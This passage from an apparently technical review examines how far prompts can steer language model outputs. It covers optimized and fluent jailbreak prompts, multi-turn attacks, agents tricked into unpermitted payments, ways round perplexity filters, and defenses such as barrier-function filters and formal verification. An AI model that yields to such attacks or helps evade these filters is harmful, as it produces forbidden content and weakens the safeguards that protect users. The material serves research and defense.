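This hardly matters for a single next token, since five tokens at that limit already allow up to 100,000 prompts. It matters much more for long outputs, because the counting bound implies that forcing arbitrary strings of $r$ tokens takes fluent prompts of about $4.7r$ tokens. Asking the model to repeat the string doesn't avoid this, because a prompt that contains a random string isn't fluent. If the target is an ordinary sentence, though, a request to repeat it is about as fluent as the sentence.

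The count compares how many prompts the controller can choose from, not how often those prompts succeed. Ten billion fluent prompts could all lead to the same few outputs. But a plain instruction to answer "Paris" may work where a huge sample of random strings fails, because the model learned from text that pairs instructions with answers. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Readable and unreadable prompts compared

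Requiring a prompt to be fluent seems to reduce accuracy very little when the prompt only has to help a model choose between a few labels. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) looked for five-token prompts that help GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) classify reviews and news items. At every step, their algorithm adjusts the prompt's vectors using gradients, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and moves each vector to the nearest real token. The table gives the accuracy of some of these prompts, with perplexity in brackets.

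| Task | No prompt | No fluency penalty | With fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.5% | 87.6% (over 1,000,000) | 87.5% (13.1) |
| Amazon reviews | 75.8% | 82.2% (over 1,000,000) | 83.1% (5.1) |
| News topics | 49.7% | 69.3% (over 100,000) | 71.1% (281) |

The fluent prompt for film reviews was `Kubrick, "The Shining`, which is readable but isn't an instruction to classify anything.

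These are selected examples. In a larger comparison with ten-token prompts, the penalty raised average accuracy on all three tasks, but the average log-perplexity was still about 10. If the logarithms are natural, that is a perplexity of roughly 20,000, so the average prompt was far from fluent. The gain in accuracy is also odd, since a perfect search could find every fluent prompt without the penalty. Either the search without the penalty missed better prompts, or it found prompts that overfit the training examples.

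Imitating the full range of replies to a prompt is a harder test. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions and generated 100 replies to each with Vicuna-7B, a chat model. For each instruction, they used greedy coordinate gradient to find another prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. They measured the remaining mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole replies, whereas Wang and colleagues used it for single tokens.

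The search often produced an unreadable "evil twin" that worked much like the original prompt. For the instruction "Describe the star formation process", the twin had a divergence of 4.4 from the original, while a readable guess by GPT-4, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had 16.3. These divergences use natural logarithms, so a typical reply to the original instruction was about 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's version.

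Melamed and colleagues also ran the search with a fluency penalty. The version without the penalty came closer to the original in 70 of 100 cases. Their printed formula gives the penalty the wrong sign, which would reward improbable prompts, but the reported prompts did become more fluent. The two searches started from different GPT-4 suggestions, which adds noise without favoring either version. More seriously, the penalized prompts were still garbled, so the comparison doesn't show what readable prompts can do.

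The experiment also cannot show that some behavior requires an unreadable prompt, because every set of replies came from a readable instruction that reproduces them perfectly.

Restricting the vocabulary made no clear difference. Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, keeping those that occur in a collection of English text. This reduces the choice per token only from 15.0 to 14.1 bits, a much smaller reduction than a perplexity limit makes.

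Whether an unreadable prompt has a fluent equivalent may depend on how the prompt works. If a model treats the string as a noisy version of a sentence, the sentence itself should have much the same effect. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models can read such strings. The researchers searched for garbled versions of short texts that two models could translate back into the originals, then asked five other models questions about the texts. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

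| Questions | Original text | Shuffled words with added symbols | Garbled text found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search started from the shuffled text, so the garbled versions kept many of the original words, and some of the correct answers probably come from those words alone. The search still added 26 or 27 percentage points. But Duan and colleagues selected strings that models could translate into sentences, and a string optimized only to force an output may have no such translation.

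Some evidence suggests that many optimized prompts work differently from sentences. Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a marker for unknown text and found that this generally changed an optimized twin's effect more than the original instruction's, so even tokens that look like noise seem to contribute. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes earlier work in which optimized prompts often activated different paths through a model than comparable natural text did, although results on their sensitivity to word order are mixed.

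The best evidence that fluent prompts can make a model produce exact strings comes from Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They trained a language model, the investigator, to write a prompt for any given output. It first learned to predict prompts from outputs, using pairs collected by running the target model on ordinary prompts. Further training favored prompts that made the given output more likely, and the objective also included terms for fluency and variety.

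With the best of 25 fluent prompts per string, Llama-3.1 8B produced the exact text of 98.8% of 574 strings that models are supposed to avoid. The published figure for greedy coordinate gradient is 57.0%, but Li and colleagues warn that the two aren't directly comparable, because the published figure is for Llama 2 and a different selection of strings. The fluent prompts could also be up to 128 tokens long. At a perplexity of 10, a prompt of that length carries 425 bits of choice, equivalent to 27 freely chosen tokens.

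Many of the investigator's prompts asked the model to repeat the target, so copying probably explains part of the high success rate. Other fluent prompts also work, because the investigator still reached at least 95% of the strings in later rounds of training that penalized strategies it had already used. The same prompts were much less successful on other models, at 75.8% for Llama-3.3 70B and about 9% to 12% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates underestimate what fluent prompts could reach, because the investigator had trained only against the smaller Llama model.

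None of these experiments directly measures how $R_y^{k,b}(x_0)$ changes with $b$. Researchers could measure this by repeating Bhargava and colleagues' next-token test at several perplexity limits, with the same texts, targets and search effort. The evidence so far suggests that readable prompts reach most readable targets if the prompts can be longer, but it is still unknown how much harder random tokens and strings are to reach when prompts must be fluent.

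### How often a rare output would come up

A fluent prompt that produces a given output may exist but almost never occur in ordinary use. A ten-token prompt with a perplexity of 10, for example, has a probability of one in ten billion under the model that scores it. The chance of an output is the total probability of all the prompts that lead to it, which depends on how people write.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a prompt drawn from a specified distribution makes a chosen token rank first, so that the model outputs it as the next token under greedy decoding. Their targets had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. At a probability of $10^{-6}$, random sampling with that budget finds no example about 94% of the time.

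Importance sampling draws prompts from a second distribution that makes the target output more common, then corrects for this by weighting each success. Suppose one kind of prompt leads to the output and makes up one in a million prompts in the original distribution, but one in 100 in the new one. Each success then counts as 1/10,000. About 100 of 10,000 draws should succeed, for a total weight of 0.01. Dividing that by the 10,000 draws gives the correct answer of one in a million.

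One of Wu and Hilton's two versions adjusts the probabilities at each token position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, with steps modeled on greedy coordinate gradient. Both have to find prompts that produce the target, so a successful run also proves the target is reachable.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such a prompt. It collects the vectors that enter the last layer, splits each into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these in which the target ranks first.

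On models with one, two and four layers, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. The researchers estimated the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. For a target with a probability of $10^{-9}$, that yields only around four successes, so the estimate could easily be off by half.

Extrapolation might do better when examples are very hard to find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives an estimate of about $2^{-256}$ for its probability. This estimate doesn't establish that any allowed input produces the code.

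*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones, each of which takes far fewer samples to estimate. A probability of $10^{-9}$, for example, is the product of nine steps with a probability of one in ten each.

These results don't yet apply to ordinary use. Wu and Hilton drew each token of a prompt independently, so even their "English" prompts were jumbled words. Their outputs were also single tokens.

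In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the elicitation probability of full questions, which is the chance that a sampled reply to a question shows a certain behavior. They use a small set of questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They assume that $-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is the highest elicitation probability, increases linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, and they fit the line to the ten highest values in the small set.

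Suppose the highest value is typically $10^{-8}$ among 100 questions and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 questions and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A test of 100 questions would probably miss the behavior, although a larger set contains a question that often produces it.

In tests with requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

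Small risks also add up. A million questions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular output have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, which another model wrote in these experiments. Like the sampling guarantees of Cheng and colleagues, the forecasts don't cover someone who keeps adapting prompts until one works.

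### What perplexity filters exclude

A service can compute the perplexity of each message and reject those above a limit. This should stop most unreadable optimized prompts, since the ones Shi and colleagues found without a penalty had perplexities above 100,000. Melamed and colleagues mention such filters as a possible defense but don't test them.

For very short prompts, a strict perplexity filter even makes an exhaustive check possible. At most about 11 billion prompts of up to ten tokens have a perplexity of 10 or less. A program can list them by building prompts one token at a time and dropping any beginning whose probability falls below $10^{-10}$, because adding tokens never makes a text more probable. Listing and testing them requires at most about 100 billion model runs. At the speed Bhargava and colleagues report for their 7-billion-parameter model, that would take 3 to 12 years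 on one graphics processor, or one to four days on a thousand. If none of them produced a given output from a given imposed state, the output would be unreachable from that state within those limits.

But a limit of 10 would block many ordinary short messages, and a filter loose enough for normal use leaves far too many prompts to test exhaustively. At a limit of 100, for example, the bound on the number of prompts rises to $10^{20}$ for ten-token prompts and $10^{200}$ for 100-token prompts.

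A perplexity filter can't block an output that some fluent prompt produces, and Li and colleagues' results suggest there are many such outputs. It can also miss a short stretch of gibberish in a long message. Ten tokens with a perplexity of 50,000 and 90 tokens with a perplexity of 5 have a combined perplexity of only about 13. Scoring short sections separately helps but raises more false alarms, because names, code and rare words can make a short section of legitimate text look improbable.

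## Whether a conversation reaches further than a single prompt

Most of the prompts discussed so far were complete before the model wrote anything. In a conversation, the user can read each reply before choosing the next message, and the replies stay in the context. Either could let the user reach outputs that no single prompt produces.

### Planning a conversation in advance

In open-loop control of a dialogue, the user fixes all the messages $u_0, \dots, u_{t-1}$ before the conversation starts. In closed-loop control, the user instead follows a rule that gives each message from the text so far:

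$$u_i = \pi_i(x_0, \dots, x_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is the imposed state and $x_i$ is the model's reply at turn $i$.

If the model is deterministic, feedback doesn't enlarge the reachable set. Suppose a feedback rule leads to the target from a given imposed state. The user can run it once and write down the messages. Sending those messages from the same imposed state produces the same replies and reaches the target. Cheng and colleagues define reachability by the existence of a sequence of messages, so under greedy decoding their reachable set already contains every output that feedback could reach. But to write the messages without a trial run, the user has to know the model well enough to predict its replies.

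When a model samples its outputs, feedback can make more of them reachable. Suppose a model answers the first message with "red" or "blue", each with probability one half, and gives the target output only if the user then repeats the color. A fixed list of messages (open loop) succeeds half the time, while a user who reads the reply (closed loop) always succeeds. If the target requires three such rounds, the fixed list succeeds 12.5% of the time. At a probability threshold of 0.9, the target is therefore reachable only in closed loop.

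Feedback also helps when the user doesn't know the imposed state. Suppose a hidden system prompt contains a number from 1 to 1,000, and the model outputs the target once the user guesses the number. Ten guesses fixed in advance succeed 1% of the time if every number is equally likely. If the model answers "higher" or "lower" after each guess, ten guesses are always enough. For each hidden number, a single message produces the target, so the target is reachable without feedback, which only helps the user find that message.

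### More text and more attempts

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) cites near-perfect reported success rates for several multi-turn attack methods. These rates don't show how much the attacker gained from reading the replies, because a longer conversation also contains more control tokens and gives the model more chances to produce the target.

A fair comparison gives the single prompt as many control tokens as the whole conversation. Dividing a fixed number of tokens into several messages adds little choice. Ten tokens can be divided into messages in $2^9 = 512$ ways, so under greedy decoding the number of final replies a conversation can reach is at most 512 times the counting bound for a single prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one extra control token would raise the single-prompt bound 50,000-fold.

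It also has to allow the same number of attempts. If a single prompt succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If a single prompt succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A ten-turn method that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore do worse than ten separate attempts, even though its success rate is six times that of a single prompt. Only a rate above 65% would be evidence of a gain from the conversation, and part of that gain could still come from the extra text.

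The 65% figure assumes every target has the same 10% chance of success on each attempt. If one target in ten always succeeds and the others never do, repeating the attempts leaves the rate at 10%. If half the targets have a 20% chance and the rest have none, ten attempts reach 45%. Researchers should therefore measure the baseline by running the repeated attempts. They also need a different prompt for each attempt under greedy decoding.

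Turns within one conversation are not independent attempts, because a failed reply stays in the context and can influence the next one. Starting a new conversation would at least remove the failed reply. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a model after reinforcement learning on single-turn problems. In nearly 70% of the cases where the model answered a question wrongly five turns in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

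*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) includes a control of this kind, but the task is to find 150 errors planted in 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code. One condition continues the review in a second round, while another repeats it independently. The paper concludes that multi-turn review doesn't improve verification.

### The model's replies as part of the state

Each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so the model writes part of its own state, and the user spends no control tokens on that part. This can change later answers even if the user ignores the replies. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put the same healthcare questions to 19 model configurations, either within one conversation or separately. When choosing between two patients, the models decided to allocate at random in 83% of cases within a conversation, but in 64% when asked separately. The same questions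 were used in both conditions, so the difference doesn't require any adaptation by the user. (The paper's main findings held in both formats.)

A user could try to recreate a conversation in a single prompt by including an invented transcript. However, a service running a chat model marks each speaker's turn with special tokens. If the service removes these tokens from users' messages or treats them as ordinary characters, the whole transcript stays inside the user's turn. The model then processes a different token sequence than it would in a real conversation, so its next token may differ.

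Turn markers can affect which outputs a user can reach. Suppose a model outputs a certain word only if the context contains the marker for its own turn at least twice. An ordinary user can't get the word with any single message, but any second message produces it. A trained model's dependence on the markers is less clear-cut, and an invented transcript in a single message may have much the same effect as a real conversation.

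What a conversation adds therefore depends on who controls the message history. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users of standard web chatbots can't forge the model's earlier replies. A developer who supplies the whole history with each request can write text into the model's turns, if the service permits it. A single request can then recreate any conversation that fits in the context window, including ones with replies the model would never have given. Under greedy decoding, this means that real turns don't let the developer reach any additional outputs.

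### Tests on the same models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared sending one message with sending two to the same target models. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write messages that draw out a chosen behavior. The table shows their success rates, averaged over five target models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

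| Behavior | One new message | Two new messages | Models on which two did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 41.8% | 38.7% | 3 of 5 |
| Ignoring a preference stated earlier | 14.6% | 19.3% | 5 of 5 |
| Producing harmful content | 76.8% | 35.0% | 1 of 5 |

Only the last row compares a conversation with a single prompt, because the tests in the other two rows started from an existing conversation. On harmful content, the two-message version did far worse on four models and about the same on the fifth. The paper's headline averages of 45%, 19% and 77% match the result of taking the better version for each target model.

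A second message can't make an output less reachable if the user may stop after the first. The lower rates must therefore come from the training, which failed to find good pairs of messages. In a further test with one to three messages and equal numbers of training passes, the success rate fell as the number of messages rose. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer conversations make it harder to work out which message led to success, and that the model writing the messages initially tends to write direct requests. They also report that the two-message version found failures in later turns that the one-message version had missed, so using both covered more cases.

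Learned messages were clearly better than fixed test questions at making models abandon a correct answer. The fixed questions, from a benchmark published in February 2024, succeeded in at most 1.4% of cases on four of the five models. But on ignored preferences, the benchmark's conversations succeeded 25% of the time on average, more than either learned version. That task had only 20 conversations, so each one counts for five percentage points.

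These results provide little evidence of how much it helps to read a reply before writing the next message. In one example, Qwen3-8B kept its correct answer about a tennis final after the user's first objection but dropped it after the second. The user might have succeeded with the same two objections written in advance. Huang and colleagues also found that their trained models tended to settle on one message pattern that worked for many questions, which suggests that most of the learning took place between conversations. Researchers could test this by replaying the messages from successful conversations in new ones with the same model. If the model samples its replies, the drop in success would show how much the original success depended on responding to them.

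*David vs. Goliath* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, found similar peak success rates for one message with a larger token budget (73.1%) and for up to three messages (77.4%).

*APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make payments it wasn't permitted to make. In the six attack categories compared in both formats, 10 of 36,637 single-turn attempts and 130 of 34,913 multi-turn attempts succeeded. The multi-turn success rate was nearly 14 times the single-turn rate, but 112 of the 130 successes came from one category, and the paper traces them to a single technique. Without that category, the counts are 9 and 18, a difference small enough to be chance. A higher average for conversations may therefore depend on a few attacks that need several turns.

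At another difficulty level, where the prompt instructs the model to make the payment, 51.6% of the multi-turn runs ended in a payment on the first turn, so the later messages contributed nothing to those results.

### Drift in long conversations

A model might also drift from its original task over a long conversation without anyone deliberately steering it. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift at each turn as the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_t$ between the next-token distributions of a test model and GPT-4.1. The divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing steadily.

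In simulated customer-service conversations, the test models played the customers. Reminding them of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well they kept to their roles rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The reminders were a form of open-loop control because their timing was fixed in advance.

To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next in a separate rewriting task:

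$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $a = 29.2$ and $b = -1.43$, so $D^* \approx 20.4$. The paper interprets the negative slope as a restoring force that pulls the model back. But purely random values around a fixed average also give a slope of about $-1$, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The slopes without reminders ranged from $-0.96$ to $-1.43$, so they are weak evidence of a restoring force.

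With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was $-2.44$. According to the fitted equation, each deviation from $D^*$ is then followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the process never settles. The paper also states that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but its estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The rewriting conversations had only eight turns, too few to draw firm conclusions about long-run behavior. These fits don't resolve whether closed-loop operation is stable, which Soatto and colleagues had left as an open question.

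Drift that stays stable under one set of messages may not stay stable under another. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), which uses conversations designed to get around safeguards, safety scores stayed level for three or four turns and then fell sharply.

### Feedback for the defender

A defender can also respond to the conversation as it develops. In control theory, a barrier function gives each state a number that is negative only inside a safe set, and the controller allows only actions that keep the number negative. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) describes how to learn such a function from example conversations.

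Their system turns the user's $k$-th message into a vector $u_k$ that summarizes its meaning. A neural network $f$ updates a hidden state, starting from zero:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$$

A second network predicts how a judge would score the model's reply. The safety predictor $h(x_{k-1}, u_k)$ is the probability of an unsafe score minus the probability of the most likely safe score. The filter blocks the message unless $h$ is negative. Suppose an unsafe score has a probability of 40% and each of four safe scores has a probability of 15%. Then $h = 0.25$ and the filter blocks the message, although the reply would probably have been safe.

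The barrier function covers the worst message the user could send next:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}_{k-1}} h(x, u) + \eta$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_{k-1}$ contains the vectors of all reasonable messages at that point in the conversation, and $\eta \geq 0$ is a safety margin. Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if, at every turn,

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1}) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}_{k-1}} \phi_{k+1}(f(x_{k-1}, u)) < 0$$

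The inequalities require that no reasonable message can lead to an unsafe reply now, or to a state from which the next message could produce one. The second inequality excludes conversations that still look harmless but have become easy to exploit.

Nobody can compute these maxima over every reasonable message. For training, Hu and colleagues assume that the messages in their attack data are the worst possible, so they check the inequalities only for those. If an attacker finds a worse message, the proof no longer applies. The proof also holds only if the learned networks predict the real model correctly, but two messages with nearly the same meaning vector can lead to different replies.

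Another limitation is that the filter updates its state using the user's messages but not the model's actual replies, which it only predicts. If the same messages lead to a refusal in one conversation and to compliance in another, the filter assigns both conversations the same state. Hu and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that replies have consistent meanings across random seeds.

A filter could meet any safety condition by blocking every message, so its effect on harmless requests matters too. Hu and colleagues report that their filter outperformed safety training, safety prompts and lightweight filters, with a better balance between safety, helpfulness and unnecessary refusals.

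In a later test by Miah and colleagues, seven multi-turn attack methods succeeded 74.9% of the time on average against an undefended model and 31.4% against the best of six existing defenses. The barrier filter was one of the six, so the attacks succeeded against it at least 31.4% of the time on average. The filter therefore didn't keep conversations inside a safe set in practice.

Miah and colleagues' defense, TRACE, reduced the average attack success rate to 14.5%. It trains a model to read the whole conversation, including its own replies, and to weigh a harmless and a hostile interpretation before deciding whether to answer, limit its answer or refuse. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of requests in tests for unnecessary refusals. TRACE's training data included conversations from five of the seven attack methods, which probably gave it an advantage over some of the other defenses.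 At a 14.5% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time if every target were equally vulnerable.

Other defenses track different states or act on them differently:

- *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a running record of changes in topic, accumulated disclosures and weakening refusals. It measures how many turns pass before the system detects a problem.
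- *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies learned barrier functions to the model's internal vectors and changes those vectors when they approach an unsafe region. Replacing its nonlinear barriers with linear ones more than tripled the rate of harmful output.
- *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) chooses replies with their later effects in mind. It treats the user's relationship with the system as a hidden state and limits the estimated probability of reaching a harmful stage within a set number of turns.

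The last of these is closest to the closed-loop rule defined above, with the roles reversed, because the system chooses its messages in response to the user's. It accepts a reply only if at least one safe and useful continuation meets the limit under every candidate model of the user. The limit doesn't cover a user who behaves unlike any of those models.

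## Bounding every possible output from outside

Proving that a forbidden output is unreachable requires an outer bound that doesn't contain it. A failed search can't provide that proof, and neither can the sampled estimates of Cheng and colleagues.

With at most one control token, the three-token model from the first section can reach only b and c. Suppose a is forbidden. The outer bound {b, c} proves that a can't appear. The outer bound {a, b, c} is also valid, but it doesn't show whether a can appear, because a loose bound may include outputs the model can't reach. A verifier, the program that computes such bounds, can therefore return "safe" or "don't know". To return "unsafe", it needs a prompt that produces the forbidden output.

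### Following a set of inputs through the model

A verifier starts with a set that contains every allowed input vector. For each operation in the model, it then computes a set that contains every possible result. If the target token's highest possible score is below another token's lowest possible score, the target can't rank first for any input in the set.

The simplest sets are intervals, which give each number a lower and an upper limit. If $x$ lies in [1, 2] and $y$ in [0, 1], then $x + y$ lies in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic is fast, but it doesn't account for how numbers depend on each other. For example, it gives $x - x$ the range [−1, 1], even though $x - x$ is always 0.

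This loss builds up even in a model that only rotates its input. If we rotate all points whose two coordinates lie between −1 and 1 by 45 degrees, the corners reach $\sqrt{2}$ on each axis, so the new intervals are wider by that factor. Eight such rotations return every point to its starting position, but the intervals have grown to [−16, 16].

Linear relaxation avoids this by writing the limits of each number $h$ as linear functions of the input $x$:

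$$a \cdot x + c \;\le\; h(x) \;\le\; b \cdot x + d$$

The eight rotations then cancel exactly. For a curved function, the verifier chooses one straight line below the curve and one above it. For an exponential, the lower line is a tangent and the upper line passes through the curve's two endpoints. If the inputs fill a ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$, the minimum of the lower line $a \cdot x + c$ is $a \cdot x_0 + c - r\|a\|$.

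Zonotopes also keep track of shared causes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a center plus a list of directions, called generators, along each of which a point may move by any amount between −1 and 1:

$$x = c + g_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + g_n\varepsilon_n, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1$$

Two numbers that contain the same $\varepsilon_i$ change together. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard introduced zonotopes in 2005 to check systems that mix continuous and discrete behavior, and Gehr and colleagues first applied them to neural networks in 2018.

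### Products of two uncertain numbers

In a simple network, one factor in every multiplication is a fixed weight. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in these products depend on the input. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first verifier to handle such products.

Suppose $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Then $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying it out gives a linear lower limit, and the same argument with $u_y - y$ gives an upper one:

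$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

The gap between the product and either limit, averaged over all values of $x$ and $y$, is the product of the two half-widths. The average gap is therefore 0.0001 when both numbers have an uncertainty of ±0.01, and 1 when the uncertainty is ±1.

Very different lines can have the same average gap. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, then $-x - y - 1$ and $x + y - 1$ are both valid lower limits for $xy$, each with an average gap of 1. At the point (1, 1), the first gives −3, while the second gives 1, which is the exact product. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, therefore blend such lines and tune the blend for the property they want to prove. They report that this verified 85% of the cases that existing methods could not.

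*Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that zonotopes can represent sums exactly but not products. Suppose $x = 1 + \varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ lies between −1 and 1. Its square is $1 + 2\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_1^2$, and a zonotope can't represent the last term because it isn't linear. That term lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier can replace it with $0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is a new variable with the same range as $\varepsilon_1$. The result ranges from −1 to 4, while the true square ranges from 0 to 4. However, the result still contains $\varepsilon_1$, so terms it shares with $x$ can cancel. For $x^2 - 2x$ the zonotope gives [−1, 0], which is exact, while interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

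Since multiplications keep adding generators, verifiers merge or drop some along the way to stay fast, which loosens the bound again.

### Softmax

Suppose that a token gives one token an attention score in [1, 2] and another a score in [0, 1]. The first attention weight is lowest when both scores are 1, which makes it 0.50, and highest when the scores are 2 and 0, which makes it 0.88. Naive interval arithmetic follows the softmax formula one operation at a time:

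1. The exponentials lie in [2.72, 7.39] and [1, 2.72].
2. Their sum lies in [3.72, 10.11].
3. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest sum gives 0.27, and dividing the largest numerator by the smallest sum gives 1.99.

The computed range, [0.27, 1.99], is 4.5 times as wide as the true range, and its upper limit is impossible because no attention weight can exceed 1. That limit comes from giving the first token a score of 2 in the numerator but 1 in the denominator.

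Rewriting the weight as $1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$ removes the contradiction, because the interval for $s_2 - s_1$ is [−2, 0] and the weight's interval is exactly [0.50, 0.88]. The second weight lies in [0.12, 0.50]. The output bounds can still be too loose, because treating the two intervals separately ignores that the weights add up to 1. If both tokens have a value of 10, the output is always 10, but the computed range is 6.2 to 13.8.

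*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that handles softmax with zonotopes. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists a constraint on the sum of the softmax weights among the techniques that made DeepT more precise. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds on softmax as a whole. In tests on small attention networks, these bounds certified significantly more of 500 images than looser ones did.

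Linear relaxation also requires the lower line for each exponential to stay above zero. Otherwise the lower bound on the sum in the denominator could reach zero, and the weight would have no upper limit. For scores in [0, 4], the tangent at the midpoint falls to −7.4 at a score of 0. Shi and colleagues move the point of contact to just under 1, which keeps the line positive. The resulting bound is loose at a score of 4, where the line gives 10.8 and the true exponential is 54.6.

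### Normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear and easy to bound, but the division is much harder. If the set contains a vector whose entries are all equal, the standard deviation can be zero, and its reciprocal has no upper limit. Most models add a small constant to prevent division by zero, so the limit is finite but very large.

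The true result is never that large, because no entry of a normalized vector with $d$ entries can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size. A verifier can cap its bounds at this value, but the limit is weak when $d$ is in the thousands.

Shi and colleagues avoided most of the problem by removing the division from the models they verified. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the bounds became tighter. But their certificates apply to a modified transformer, and making the same change to an existing model would require retraining it.

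### How slack grows with depth

Each operation receives sets that are already too large, which makes its own error larger. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. They let the vector of one word move by up to a distance $r$ and looked for the largest $r$ at which they could still prove that the label stays the same. The table shows average distances for ten Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the label.

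| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Adding a second layer shrinks the interval result about 1,400-fold, and adding a third shrinks it another 300-fold. The linear relaxation's certified distance shrinks much less, but it still falls from 48% of the last column to 7%. The last column hardly changes, so most of that fall probably comes from looser bounds rather than a real loss of robustness.

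A small certified distance may not cover any change of text. If no other word's vector lies within 0.072 of the original word's, the certificate covers only changes that a user can't make by typing.

These models were small, with at most three layers and vectors of 256 entries. In a test on models with vectors of 64 entries, the method took about 25 seconds on one graphics processor. A version that traced every bound back to the input took 140 to 181 seconds and was hardly more precise. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because the techniques of the time couldn't verify them tightly.

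Later verifiers are better, but they prove the same kind of property. Bonaert and colleagues report that their verifier, DeepT, certifies distances 28 times as large as the previous best. Huang and colleagues state that DeepT improves speed but doesn't beat the earlier method based on backward propagation. The two claims may compare DeepT with different versions of that method, since Shi and colleagues tested several. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also looks for the largest safe distance around one given input. It covers only encoders, which here means transformers that classify text and don't generate it.

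### From changed words to a free prompt

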